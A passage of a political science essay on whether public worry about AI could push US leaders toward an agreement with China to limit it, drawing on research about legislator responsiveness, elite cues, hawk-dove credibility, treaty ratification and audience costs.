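Even stable and independent opinion has no effect unless politicians take notice. The political scientist V. O. Key defined public opinion as "those opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". By that definition, a poll is only evidence about public opinion, and a politician's guess about next year's voters may matter more. Key therefore gave great weight to latent opinion. When Kennedy feared that he could not leave Vietnam and win re-election, he was guessing how voters would judge a withdrawal that had not yet happened.

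Leaders may also hide their attention to the public. Franklin Roosevelt used a secret pollster because he thought it unwise to be seen taking advice from one. A president who publicly dismisses worry about AI may therefore be studying it closely. This makes the theory hard to disprove, since its defenders can say that any leader who ignores the polls expected voters to forget. The theory is useful only if they can specify in advance when leaders will respond.

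Page and Shapiro found that opinion regularly changed before policy did, as one would expect if leaders were responding to the public. But the public and the government might both have been responding to the same event, with the government reacting more slowly. Peace Science Digest discusses research on the campaign against the Islamic State, where a clear threat produced public support and military action independently, so majority support did not cause the action. A serious AI accident would make it similarly hard to tell whether opinion had changed policy, because officials and voters would be frightened at the same time.

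Politicians can also misjudge public opinion. Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much support from international organisations could sway it. Heaton describes British members of Parliament imagining how a tabloid would present a policy before they decide on it, and warns that such assumptions can make policy less responsive to public opinion. An American president who overestimated voters' hostility to foreign entanglements could likewise reject an AI agreement that they would have accepted.

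### Experiments on legislators

Records of past decisions rarely show what a leader would have done if the public had felt differently. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) addressed this problem in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* by running an experiment on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

In the scenario, ten terrorists come through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages, and some escape back across the border. The government is considering an attack on their bases. Some of the politicians, chosen at random, read that the public strongly supported an attack, that polls showed more than 75% of voters in favour, and that citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The others read that the public was just as strongly opposed. The politicians who read about public support were more willing to attack. In answer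 to separate questions, the politicians said they expected the government to suffer heavy political damage if it went to war against the public's wishes or refused a war the public wanted.

Chu and Recchia (2022) also ran an experiment on members of the British Parliament and found that their views on the use of force responded to public opinion. Herzog (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, extended the method to nuclear weapons, testing British parliamentarians as well as American and British officials. Participants who read that public support for a strike was high were notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The effect was weaker when the strike was retaliation for a nuclear attack.

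In the nuclear experiment, public opinion made politicians more willing to do something terrible. There is no reason to think that politicians' responsiveness to the public favours restraint. If most Americans came to see AI as a race they were losing, politicians who respond to public opinion would speed up AI development.

Tomz and colleagues also studied how voters can influence policy by choosing different leaders. Citizens in Israel and the United States compared pairs of imaginary parties or candidates whose features varied at random. In Israel, these features included economic, security and religious policy, and the leader's sex and experience. Security policy affected people's choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than personal characteristics.

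That result is less likely in real elections. The researchers showed every participant the parties' security policies in a short table, whereas a real voter may never learn a candidate's position on security. The Israeli participants also had no existing loyalty to the imaginary parties, and Lenz thinks such loyalty leads voters to adopt a party's policies as their own. Aldrich and colleagues set three conditions for foreign policy opinions to influence an election: voters must have coherent opinions, bring them to mind when they vote, and face candidates who offer different policies. The table guaranteed the second and third conditions, but it was not safe to assume either for AI in mid-2026.

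### From a survey answer to a decision

A legislator who selects "support somewhat" on an anonymous survey about an attack is not ordering one, so no general objects and nobody dies if the choice is wrong. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, offer some reassurance. They repeated several survey experiments with different levels of realism and found no evidence that calling a scenario hypothetical substantively changed the results. Adding detail about the context did weaken the effects, though, and real decisions involve a great deal of detail. The study also compared surveys only with other surveys, not with decisions made in government.

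The Israeli sample has its own weaknesses. The *Supplementary Information* to the study shows that 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and that 76% of the completed interviews came from former members of the Knesset. Former members no longer hold seats, so fear of the next election can hardly explain their answers, which may instead reflect habits from their years in office or a belief that governments ought to follow the people. However, 43% of the participants had experience of government as ministers or deputy ministers. The sample in *Atomic Responsiveness* also included sitting members of Parliament, which makes it harder to dismiss responsiveness as something only former politicians report.

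The scenario also made it easy for politicians to follow the public. It described Israel's security establishment as divided over the attack, so a politician could find respectable experts on either side. It does not show what politicians would do if nearly all their advisers opposed the majority. The scenario also described a public that was demonstrating and writing letters, which is a much stronger signal than a poll. Quinnipiac University's survey found that 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, roughly the share in the Israeli scenario, but a member of Congress who received few letters about AI could reasonably treat the two situations as different.

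Most of this evidence concerns the use of force, but arms control is a closer comparison for an agreement with China to limit AI. The president can order a military strike in a single decision, and the strike has a date and visible casualties. An AI agreement would take years of negotiation over technical matters that few voters would follow, and companies with money at stake would oppose it.

### How protest changed arms control

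*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) uses statistical analysis and case studies to examine when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Knopf found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms control. Those decisions sought joint limits with a dangerous rival, so they bear on mutual restraint more directly than any experiment about an air strike.

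Protesters had most influence over what governments talked about. Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control, but a halt to nuclear testing was not among the proposals he favoured. According to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), protests in the United States and abroad against radioactive fallout persuaded his administration that it had to give the subject priority. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan wanted to modernise the American arsenal before negotiating, but pressure from the nuclear freeze movement led his administration to begin talks earlier than it had intended.

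Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. If the two sides reached a treaty, supporters could matter again by helping a willing president win the Senate's approval. Similarly, widespread worry about AI might bring American and Chinese officials into negotiations and later help an agreement win Senate approval. It would probably not determine which systems the agreement covered or how inspectors would check compliance, and a weak treaty could satisfy the public's demand for action.

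Knopf describes several routes from protest to policy. The most familiar is to mobilise public opinion to put pressure on the political system from outside. Activists can also build coalitions with members of Congress, or strengthen officials who already want an agreement but are losing the argument within government. During the Cold War, some formed relationships with influential people in the Soviet Union. Others supplied analysis that officials found persuasive, or made a moral case, as campaigners against landmines later did. Several of these routes can work without a majority of voters, but they need organised people who care a great deal, which is what worry about AI most obviously lacked in the polls of 2026.

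### What the view predicts for AI

If the public judges for itself, concern about AI should persist even when leaders argue against it. The share of Americans who are worried should stay roughly the same after months of speeches about beating China, including among most Republicans. Layoffs, accidents or visible benefits should change that share more than speeches do. A sharp fall in worry among Trump's supporters soon after he told them not to worry, with no other news to explain it, would be strong evidence against this view.

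The second prediction is that politicians who fear latent opinion will adjust before an election, while they can still protect themselves. If so, candidates in close races would move first in the months before the November 2026 midterms, and some Republicans would call for stronger AI rules despite White House opposition. If incumbents did not change their positions and lost, voters would have changed policy by replacing them, the second of the two mechanisms that Tomz and colleagues tested. If incumbents ignored the public's worry and lost no votes over it, the claim that leaders respond would be in doubt, at least for AI.

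A responsive politician will usually look for the politically easiest way to satisfy voters. Domestic safety rules are much easier than an agreement with China, because opponents can accuse a politician who proposes an agreement of trusting Beijing. This view therefore predicts that governments will act on company regulation well before they act on a joint limit. Politicians would have a reason to go further if voters came to believe that an agreement could protect them from AI systems built in China and that domestic rules could not.

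## The view that the public constrains leaders only when elites disagree

In December 2010 the US Senate was about to vote on New START, a treaty with Russia to limit nuclear weapons. In a Pew poll, a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, use these figures to explain why they leave voters out of their account of how arms treaties pass. Voters who barely know that a treaty exists are unlikely to punish a president over it, even if most of them support it.

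Political scientists who take the middle position think the public begins to constrain leaders when someone close to a decision says publicly that it is wrong. Voters rarely follow foreign policy, but they may notice if a general resigns in protest or a senator attacks a president of her own party. If nobody objects publicly, a president can usually do what he wants, regardless of the polls.

Research on war casualties fits this account. Aldrich and colleagues describe work by Eric Larson, who found that public support for a military mission held up as casualties rose, as long as American leaders agreed on the mission. When leaders were divided, even a few casualties badly damaged support. Zaller's model predicts much the same pattern. The middle position adds that presidents know how much a public quarrel would hurt them and make concessions to prevent one.

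### Bargaining with insiders

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders makes the fullest case for that claim in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). She argues that presidents answer for decisions about war mainly to other elites. Karlin (2026), in *Shaping National Security Decisions*, lists these elites as legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials. A president has to bargain for their support, and their preferences differ from those of ordinary voters. This helps to explain how leaders start and prolong wars that the public does not want, and how a few insiders can force a president to end one.

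If a leader bargains successfully with insiders who doubt a policy, voters never hear those doubts. For example, a president might win over a doubtful general by funding a weapon the general wants, and the public would see only agreement. Agreement among insiders is therefore weak evidence that they think a policy is sound.

Matthew Baum and Philip Potter, in *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015), ask why the public constrains leaders more in some democracies than in others. They point to opposition parties and the news media. Opposition politicians have a motive to expose a leader's mistakes, but the media must carry their criticism to a large part of the public. Baum and Potter expect the most constraint in countries with several parties and wide access to news. If either is missing, voters may have sensible views but lack the information to judge their leaders by them.

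The United States falls in the middle by this standard. It has plenty of news but only two large parties, and voters know that the party out of power gains from criticising almost anything the president does. A critic from the president's own party has more to lose by speaking and is probably easier to believe.

### Which issues expert messages moved

A warning works only if people listen to the person giving it. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on about 2,000 Americans in 2012 to find out when people listen. Each participant read a short description of a foreign policy question. Some also read a view attributed to Republican experts, Democratic experts, or simply experts. The view was the same under each label.

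The table gives the results for five of the issues. Each cell shows Democrats first and Republicans second, and changes are in percentage points.

| Expert view | Agreed without any message | Change after unlabelled experts | Change after Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate over China's currency policy | 13%, 8% | +23, +16 | +12, +20 |
| Make more use of the World Trade Organization to settle disputes | 19%, 13% | +16, +23 | no clear change, +34 |
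| Shift naval forces towards China | 38%, 56% | +7, +9 | no clear change in either |
| Limit greenhouse gases through "cap and trade" | 58%, 18% | no clear change in either | −11, +11 |
| Oppose an air strike on Iran's nuclear programme | 60%, 22% | no clear change in either | no clear change in either |

On China's currency, few people in either party agreed with the experts beforehand, and almost any expert could persuade them. Even a message from Democratic experts raised Republican agreement by 18 points. On cap and trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, the parties were already far apart, and experts with no party label had no effect. Republican experts won over some Republicans but drove away as many Democrats, even though Democrats generally liked the policy. On Iran, Republican experts reduced Republican support for a strike by 14 points, but many of those people moved to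 "don't know" rather than to opposition.

Syria was an exception. Most people in both parties disagreed with the experts, who favoured intervention, so many people could have been persuaded. But the messages had little effect in 2012 and almost none when Guisinger and Saunders repeated the experiment during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013. They suspect that Americans were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. If so, experience had made people hard to persuade, as defenders of a rational public would expect.

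These experiments test only part of the middle position. Participants read one expert view and no reply to it, so the results show the effect of an unopposed message but not whom people believe when a general and a president contradict each other.

The lesson about party division may be the most useful one for AI. Voters had not split sharply by party over AI regulation in early 2026, so a warning from almost any respected source could still have influenced voters in both parties. That could change quickly. Guisinger and Saunders point out that drawing attention to an issue may polarise it, and that making an expert view partisan is a good way to stop it from spreading. Campaigners for AI restraint need more attention so that politicians fear the issue, but a president could respond by calling their warnings a Democratic cause, and many Republicans would then stop listening.

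### Why voters trust a hawk's deal more

Voters find an agreement with a rival harder to judge than most policies because they cannot check whether the rival will keep it. The president has intelligence reports and specialist advisers, so voters have to infer what he knows from what he does. What they infer depends on whether he is a hawk or a dove. A dove likes cooperation and might propose a deal even when conditions were bad. Because a hawk dislikes cooperation, voters can assume he has found good reasons if he proposes one. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, calls this the hawk's credibility advantage. Political scientists often summarise it as "only Nixon could go to China", because Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing Communism before he visited Beijing in 1972.

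Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In the main experiment, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional President Richards, who in 2027 faced tense relations with China and a dispute with it over the Arctic. The text randomly described Richards as a hawk or a dove and, independently, as a Democrat or a Republican. Some participants read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, while the others read that he had left policy unchanged.

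According to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), the withdrawal raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points if President Richards was a dove and by 12 points if he was a hawk. Participants then learned how China had responded. When China took advantage, they punished both presidents, the dove more heavily. When China cooperated, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular than if he had done nothing.

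Participants had more confidence that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk. They were also more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

The experiment probably overstates the danger of a joint limit on AI, because Richards made his concession without any promise from China. A treaty that bound both countries from the start should look less risky. However, participants read a plain description of what kind of president Richards was, whereas real reputations are open to argument. For example, before Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in 2018, Mattes and Weeks (2018) thought Trump's threats against North Korea would give him a hawk's advantage, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted it.

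Public support for reconciliation also depends on who leads the other side. In a 2019 follow-up survey of 1,455 Americans, respondents were more hostile to reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they expected his country to cheat. An American president who spent years describing China's leaders as bent on domination would therefore find it harder to defend a later agreement with them.

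### What a dove has to pay

Doves do sign arms treaties, so the advantage cannot be absolute. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can get the same kind of treaty approved at a higher price, and they use a formal model to explain the price. Suppose a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its rival devotes a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction is then:

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

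The first part is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about that competition. Hawks have a high *g*.

Take a treaty that would cut American military effort from 20% to 15% and the rival's from 10% to 5%. With invented values of *g*, the formula gives these results:

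| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Undecided senator (g = 0.9) | 1.40 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Hawk (g = 1.6) | 1.87 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

The dove prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less on the military anyway. The senator and the hawk gain only if the rival complies. If a hawkish president proposes the treaty, the senator can infer that he expects compliance. A dovish president would propose it whether or not he expected compliance, so she can't infer anything about the rival from his proposal.

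A dovish president can get around this problem by winning the endorsement of a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and they can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium.

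An endorsement can be credible even if the president gave something in return for it. A hawkish specialist would demand much more to support a treaty that he expected the rival to break, so if other senators can see that he received only a modest reward, they can infer that he thinks the treaty is safe. They can't infer this if the president rewards him in secret.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president. In 1972 Nixon won Senate approval for both parts of SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreement with the Soviet Union, by 88 votes to 2. He had agreed to invest in a new submarine and a new bomber to satisfy the country's top military officers. He gave up little by agreeing to this. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" such things anyway.

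Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. When he signed the SALT II arms control treaty in 1979, he needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whom colleagues trusted on defence. Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defence budget to grow by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3%. In December Carter announced an increase of around 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. The political scientist Dan Caldwell concluded that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in mid to late August.

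The second pair is a closer match. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, although the Democratic senator John Kerry complained that it was flimsy. Barack Obama's New START was similar and in some respects less ambitious, but he offered $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons, then raised the offer to $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, still refused to support the treaty. Obama won over another Republican, Bob Corker, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26, with only 32% of voting Republicans in favour.

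Four agreements are not enough to establish how much of this difference came from the presidents' reputations. The parties were further apart in 2010 than in 1972, and Republicans had political reasons to deny Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues accept that partisan hostility and real hawkishness produce the same behaviour in their model. All four presidents also wanted their treaties from the start, so the cases show how a willing president gets approval but provide little evidence about how the public could lead a reluctant one to seek a treaty.

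### Who could raise the alarm about AI

The head of an AI company who asks for limits on his own product should be believable because he appears to act against his interests, as a hawk does when he proposes peace. But Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. When company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, a distrustful listener could suppose that they wanted to hold back competitors. Distrust probably weakens a warning less than it weakens an endorsement. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may readily believe an executive who says his product is dangerous, but doubt him when he says a treaty with China is safe.

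Generals are better placed to judge whether a limit would leave the country exposed. In the nuclear cases, presidents needed top military officers' support but could not always rely on it to persuade senators. Presidents can also appoint officers who share their views. Maxey describes how, after the September 11 attacks, the White House used the public's confidence in the military to shield the president from blame. A president could do the same with AI by having officers publicly support the race. If a respected general said instead that an unlimited race made the country less safe, he would be hard to dismiss as naive about China.

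Religious leaders can reach people in both parties who pay little attention to politics, and they usually have no money at stake in AI. They can argue that some uses of AI are wrong, but they have no special knowledge of whether China would comply with an agreement. They are therefore more likely to create demand for a limit than to reassure people about a particular agreement.

A split inside the president's party might have the largest effect, because voters could oppose him without feeling disloyal to the party. Alley (2023) divided each party's supporters into wings by how isolationist and how militant they were, then tested whether cues from their own party changed their views of military alliances. The cues generally changed views across most of a party's wings, although some people kept their views. If the same holds for AI, a few prominent Republicans who broke with Trump could influence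 voters well beyond their own faction, but Trump could influence voters just as widely.

Any of these people might also privately agree to keep their doubts to themselves in return for, say, government contracts for a company or a new programme for a general.

### A hawkish president's limit and a dovish opposition's

If a president known for wanting to win the AI race proposed a limit with China, he should win approval fairly easily. Most doves would probably accept a modest agreement because they would prefer it to none, as Democrats did in Bush's case. Hawks in his own party might complain but would have few alternatives. Kissinger's deputy wrote of Nixon's right-wing critics in 1972 that "they have nowhere else to go". He would also have good reason to get visible Chinese concessions early, perhaps at a US–China summit, since voters in the Arctic experiment rewarded a hawk only after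 China had cooperated.

His limit would probably be weak. In the model, a moderately hawkish president offers only the smallest cut that the other country will accept, and an extreme hawk offers none. Goldfien describes a trade-off in which hawks have more credibility at home but doves want an agreement more. Public concern about AI could make a hawk more willing to seek an agreement, but only if people he fears or needs took it up.

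A dovish opposition wants to limit AI but cannot sign an agreement. It can propose a limit in Congress, and Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, finds that party politicians have incentives to act true to type there and against type as president. But undecided voters learn little from a dove's proposal about whether a limit would be safe, and the proposal could make the issue partisan. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, found that voters associate hawkishness with strong leadership, which gives doves another reason to look tough. On this account, opposition politicians would mostly campaign for domestic AI rules, and those who did call for an agreement with China would pair it with a hawkish policy, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

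If one of them became president, they would have to offer the ratification premium, which might be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and later Russia do not seem to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered. With AI, the obvious concession to hawks would be more computing power for military laboratories, but this could undermine a limit on how capable AI systems may become, and China might then refuse to sign. The president would also have to win over more people. Few interest groups take part in debates about nuclear arms control, as Kreps and colleagues note, whereas AI companies have a great deal of money at stake and lobby Congress themselves.

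### Whether voters divide first

Critics of the middle position argue that it may reverse cause and effect. Politicians study voters before speaking. A senator who breaks with the president over AI may do so because her constituents are already angry, so her dissent would result from public pressure. The experiments on Israeli and British legislators suggest that politicians do respond to opinion this way. Voters may also need insiders less than Saunders supposes, since Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that people take cues from one another.

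The experiments by Guisinger and Saunders do not resolve the objection. Outside an experiment, politicians choose when to speak, and they may keep quiet if they expect voters to disagree, as Kennedy did over Vietnam.

New START is hard for the critics to explain, though. Most Americans supported the treaty and few had heard much about it, yet senators fought over it for months. Anger among the general public cannot explain that fight, although pressure from committed Republican activists might. AI is different because people were worried about it long before any senator could vote on a treaty. Some politicians may well break with the president because voters are worried, and those politicians' dissent could then make voters take the issue more seriously.

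The most informative dissenters would be politicians with nothing to gain from dissenting, such as a retiring senator or a Republican whose voters backed the president's AI policy. If such politicians spoke out and public opinion shifted afterwards, the critics would have trouble explaining that. If only politicians in close races spoke out, and only after polls in their states had moved, public opinion would explain most of their dissent.

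## Whether voters punish broken promises or punish backing down

A voter with no opinion on limiting AI may still think badly of a president who vows never to slow AI development and then signs a treaty to slow it. Audience costs, the disapproval leaders face for going back on a public statement, could therefore stop a president from signing a limit as well as hold him to one.

### How a public threat becomes believable

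The theory of audience costs began with threats of war. A leader who would fight over an island and a leader who is bluffing both want to sound determined, so a rival has little reason to believe either of them. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed a solution in which voters make bluffing expensive:

1. A leader publicly threatens to use force unless the rival gives way.
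2. Retreat now costs her more than it did before. She would lose the island, and voters would also punish her for backing down. The second cost grows as the public confrontation goes on.
3. A leader who doesn't want to fight has reason to avoid such threats, because the rival might call her bluff.
4. The rival therefore takes a public threat seriously and is more likely to give way.

A threat can also change what the leader herself prefers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up the island would be a loss of 10 for her and a war would be a loss of 15, so she would rather give it up. If a public threat adds a penalty of 8 for backing down, giving up the island becomes a loss of 18, and she prefers war. A rival who understands this should leave the island alone unless he wants it badly enough to fight.

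The rival may have made a public threat too. If he faces the same punishment for backing down, both leaders now prefer war to retreat, although either would have given up the island a week earlier. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, explain that war can happen this way in Fearon's model if both sides commit themselves before they learn which is more determined. This is one reason to fear that public opinion makes rivalry worse.

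In Fearon's model, the side with higher audience costs is always less likely to back down, and known differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, though autocrats may face audience costs too. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in real disputes. They found that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because it can expect to stand firm while its opponent backs down. They still conclude that higher audience costs would make peace more common overall.

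Fearon assumed that voters punish backing down but said little about why. According to Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, this has puzzled researchers almost from the start. Sensible voters should be relieved if backing down avoids a bad war.

### Approval after an empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that the penalty exists. In its survey experiments, Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to send troops and then did not. American forces stayed at home in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the threat. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat.

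Tomz varied details such as the invader's motive and whether American interests were at stake, and the penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions. It was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating. When people explained their disapproval, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

An AI limit is a promise *not* to do something, so experiments on threats are only partly relevant. Leaders break promises of restraint too. In his 1861 inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but by July his army was fighting in Virginia. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, opens with this example and compares backing down from a threat with breaking a promise to stay out. In 2014 the researchers gave 2,226 Americans a scenario like Tomz's, in which the president either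 threatened to use force or said the United States would stay out, and then either kept his word or did the opposite.

Some participants also read that the president had changed course because new information suggested his original policy was no longer in America's interest, and that military experts agreed.

| What the president said | What he did | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
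| Threatened force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

A president who threatened force and then stayed out fared 22 points worse than one who promised to stay out and did. A president who promised to stay out and then used force fared 12 points worse than one who threatened force and used it. If the same pattern holds for AI, a president would lose about half as much support by breaking a promised limit as by abandoning a vow to act.

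Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. People were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who went to war after promising not to had learned something new. The threat also specified what would trigger American action, whereas the promise to stay out had no conditions, and people may have taken it to mean "for now". If the second explanation is right, voters might punish a leader more for breaking a treaty with a definite term and exact limits than for breaking the promise in this experiment.

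New information removed the penalty for breaking the promise and made the president who dropped his threat more popular than one who had never made a threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a similar pattern in 2012. In their experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% approved of one who stayed out from the start, although that difference was not statistically significant.

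### Disapproval of the threat itself

A president who makes an empty threat differs in two ways from one who stays out. He has broken his word, but he has also threatened war, and some voters would dislike that even if he kept his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the first objection an inconsistency cost and the second a belligerence cost. To separate them, researchers need to include a president who makes a threat and carries it out. The total penalty then splits into two parts, where each term is the president's approval:

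(stayed out − carried out threat) + (carried out threat − backed down)

The first bracket is the belligerence cost, though it also picks up dislike of the fighting itself. The second is the inconsistency cost. With invented numbers for hawkish and dovish voters:

| Voters | Stayed out | Carried out threat | Backed down | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 65% | 30% | −15 | 35 |
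| Doves | 60% | 42% | 40% | 18 | 2 |

An experiment like Tomz's would show a 20-point penalty in both groups, but only the hawks' penalty would give the president much reason to carry out his threat. After the threat, backing down leaves his approval 35 points lower among hawks than going to war would, but only 2 points lower among doves. Doves are mostly angry that he made the threat, and he can't undo that by going to war.

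Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the political penalty leaders face varies considerably with their constituency. Brutger and Kertzer (2018) later found in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* that hawks worry about a reputation for inconsistency, while doves worry just as much about a reputation for belligerence and meddling abroad.

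In Levy's results, the president who carried out his threat was, on average, about as popular as the one who stayed out. This suggests that people hardly minded the threat and that nearly the whole penalty was for inconsistency, though approval from hawks who liked the threat could have offset disapproval from doves.

Researchers also disagree about what voters infer from a broken commitment. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a study in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how he managed the country's reputation. In Levy's experiment, competence had a more limited role, and people worried more that other countries would stop believing American promises. If competence matters more to voters, a president could abandon an AI commitment with fairly little political damage as long as he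 looked in control. He would find it harder to limit that damage by explaining himself if voters care more about credibility.

### The search for real cases

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats that would commit them. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. They also cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs had some effect, the public was already hawkish before the leader said anything.

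They also doubt that Tomz's result applies outside surveys. A survey puts the broken threat in front of the participant, while news coverage may bury it or leave it out.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, he studied great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders avoid committing themselves in public, that their rivals ignore the commitments they do make, and that other factors explain the outcome better.

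The Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile, shows why such cases are hard to interpret. By the time the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his government's uncompromising letters to France, the British public was already furious about the French advance and hardliners in his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Observers thought publishing the letters left him unable to retreat, which looks like Fearon's mechanism. Snyder and Borghard conclude that public anger led to the commitment, so audience costs add little to the explanation. Slantchev puts more weight on the fact that publication left Salisbury unable to make even minor concessions.

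Slantchev mainly replies that Trachtenberg's first two claims conflict. If leaders avoid public commitments because they fear losing their freedom of action, those commitments must bind them to some extent. A rival who understood this would have no reason to ignore them. Slantchev also takes a counterexample from Trachtenberg's own evidence. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

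Historical records may also be a poor place to look for audience costs. Gartzke and Lupu argue in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that a leader who used the public to commit himself would be unlikely to write this down, because the public might not cooperate if it found out. Some leaders may do it by instinct. That makes the lack of documents weak evidence against the theory, though it also makes the theory hard to disprove.

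Gartzke and Lupu, who do not defend the theory, think its weakest point is the assumption that the public knows enough about what leaders are doing. With AI, a government might break its promise in secret.

### A vow to win the AI race

The Trump administration has publicly committed itself to winning the AI race. If the president later agreed with China to limit AI, opponents could quote his own words and call the agreement a surrender. If voters reacted as participants in the experiments did to a dropped threat, he could lose a great deal of support. But the experiments concern military force, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI.

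Because "winning" has no agreed meaning in AI, a president who wanted an agreement to limit it could declare that America had already won, or that the agreement preserved its lead. Snyder and Borghard describe leaders in past crises who used similar excuses, such as claiming that a rival's concessions elsewhere had made action unnecessary.

He could also cite new information, such as a test showing that an advanced model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, and point out that senior officers agree neither country should go further without a limit. In Levy's experiment, a president who changed course on grounds like these was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. But the experiment presented the new information to participants as fact. In real politics, the other party might say the president had invented it, and many voters would not know whom to believe.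 A hawk would probably persuade them more easily than a dove would.

The president may therefore lose more support for accepting a limit than for breaking his word. If Snyder and Borghard are right, voters who want America to win would oppose a limit whether or not he had promised victory. Years of speeches about a race could create more of these voters, or at least make existing ones care more. Race framing would then block an agreement mostly by changing what people want, and even a clever explanation for the president's change of mind would not satisfy these voters.

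Describing AI as a race can also restrict both governments at once. If an American president and a Chinese leader each promise victory, each may find it politically difficult to accept a limit that he would have accepted quietly a year before. Private talks reduce this problem, since neither leader has to back down in public until there is an agreement to announce, but they also give the public less chance to push for an agreement.

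### When a promise to keep a limit holds

Now suppose the president has signed a limit and is deciding whether to break it. For a simple illustration, say that breaking it would gain him 5 points of approval, perhaps because a more capable AI system helps the economy. If voters find out, he loses 8 points. With a probability *p* that they find out, his expected change in approval is:

5 − 8*p*

The president gains on average by breaking the promise if *p*, the chance of detection, is below 5/8, or 62.5%. The promise holds only if *p* is higher than that. In general, *p* has to exceed the gain divided by the penalty. If the penalty were 12 points, the figure for breaking a promise of restraint in Levy's experiment, the threshold would fall to about 42%. If it were only 4 points, the president would gain even if voters were certain to find out.

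This calculation covers only the part of the president's motivation that comes from voters, which is the part that public pressure can supply. He might also keep a limit because he expects China to abandon it if he does, or because he thinks a more capable system is too dangerous to build.

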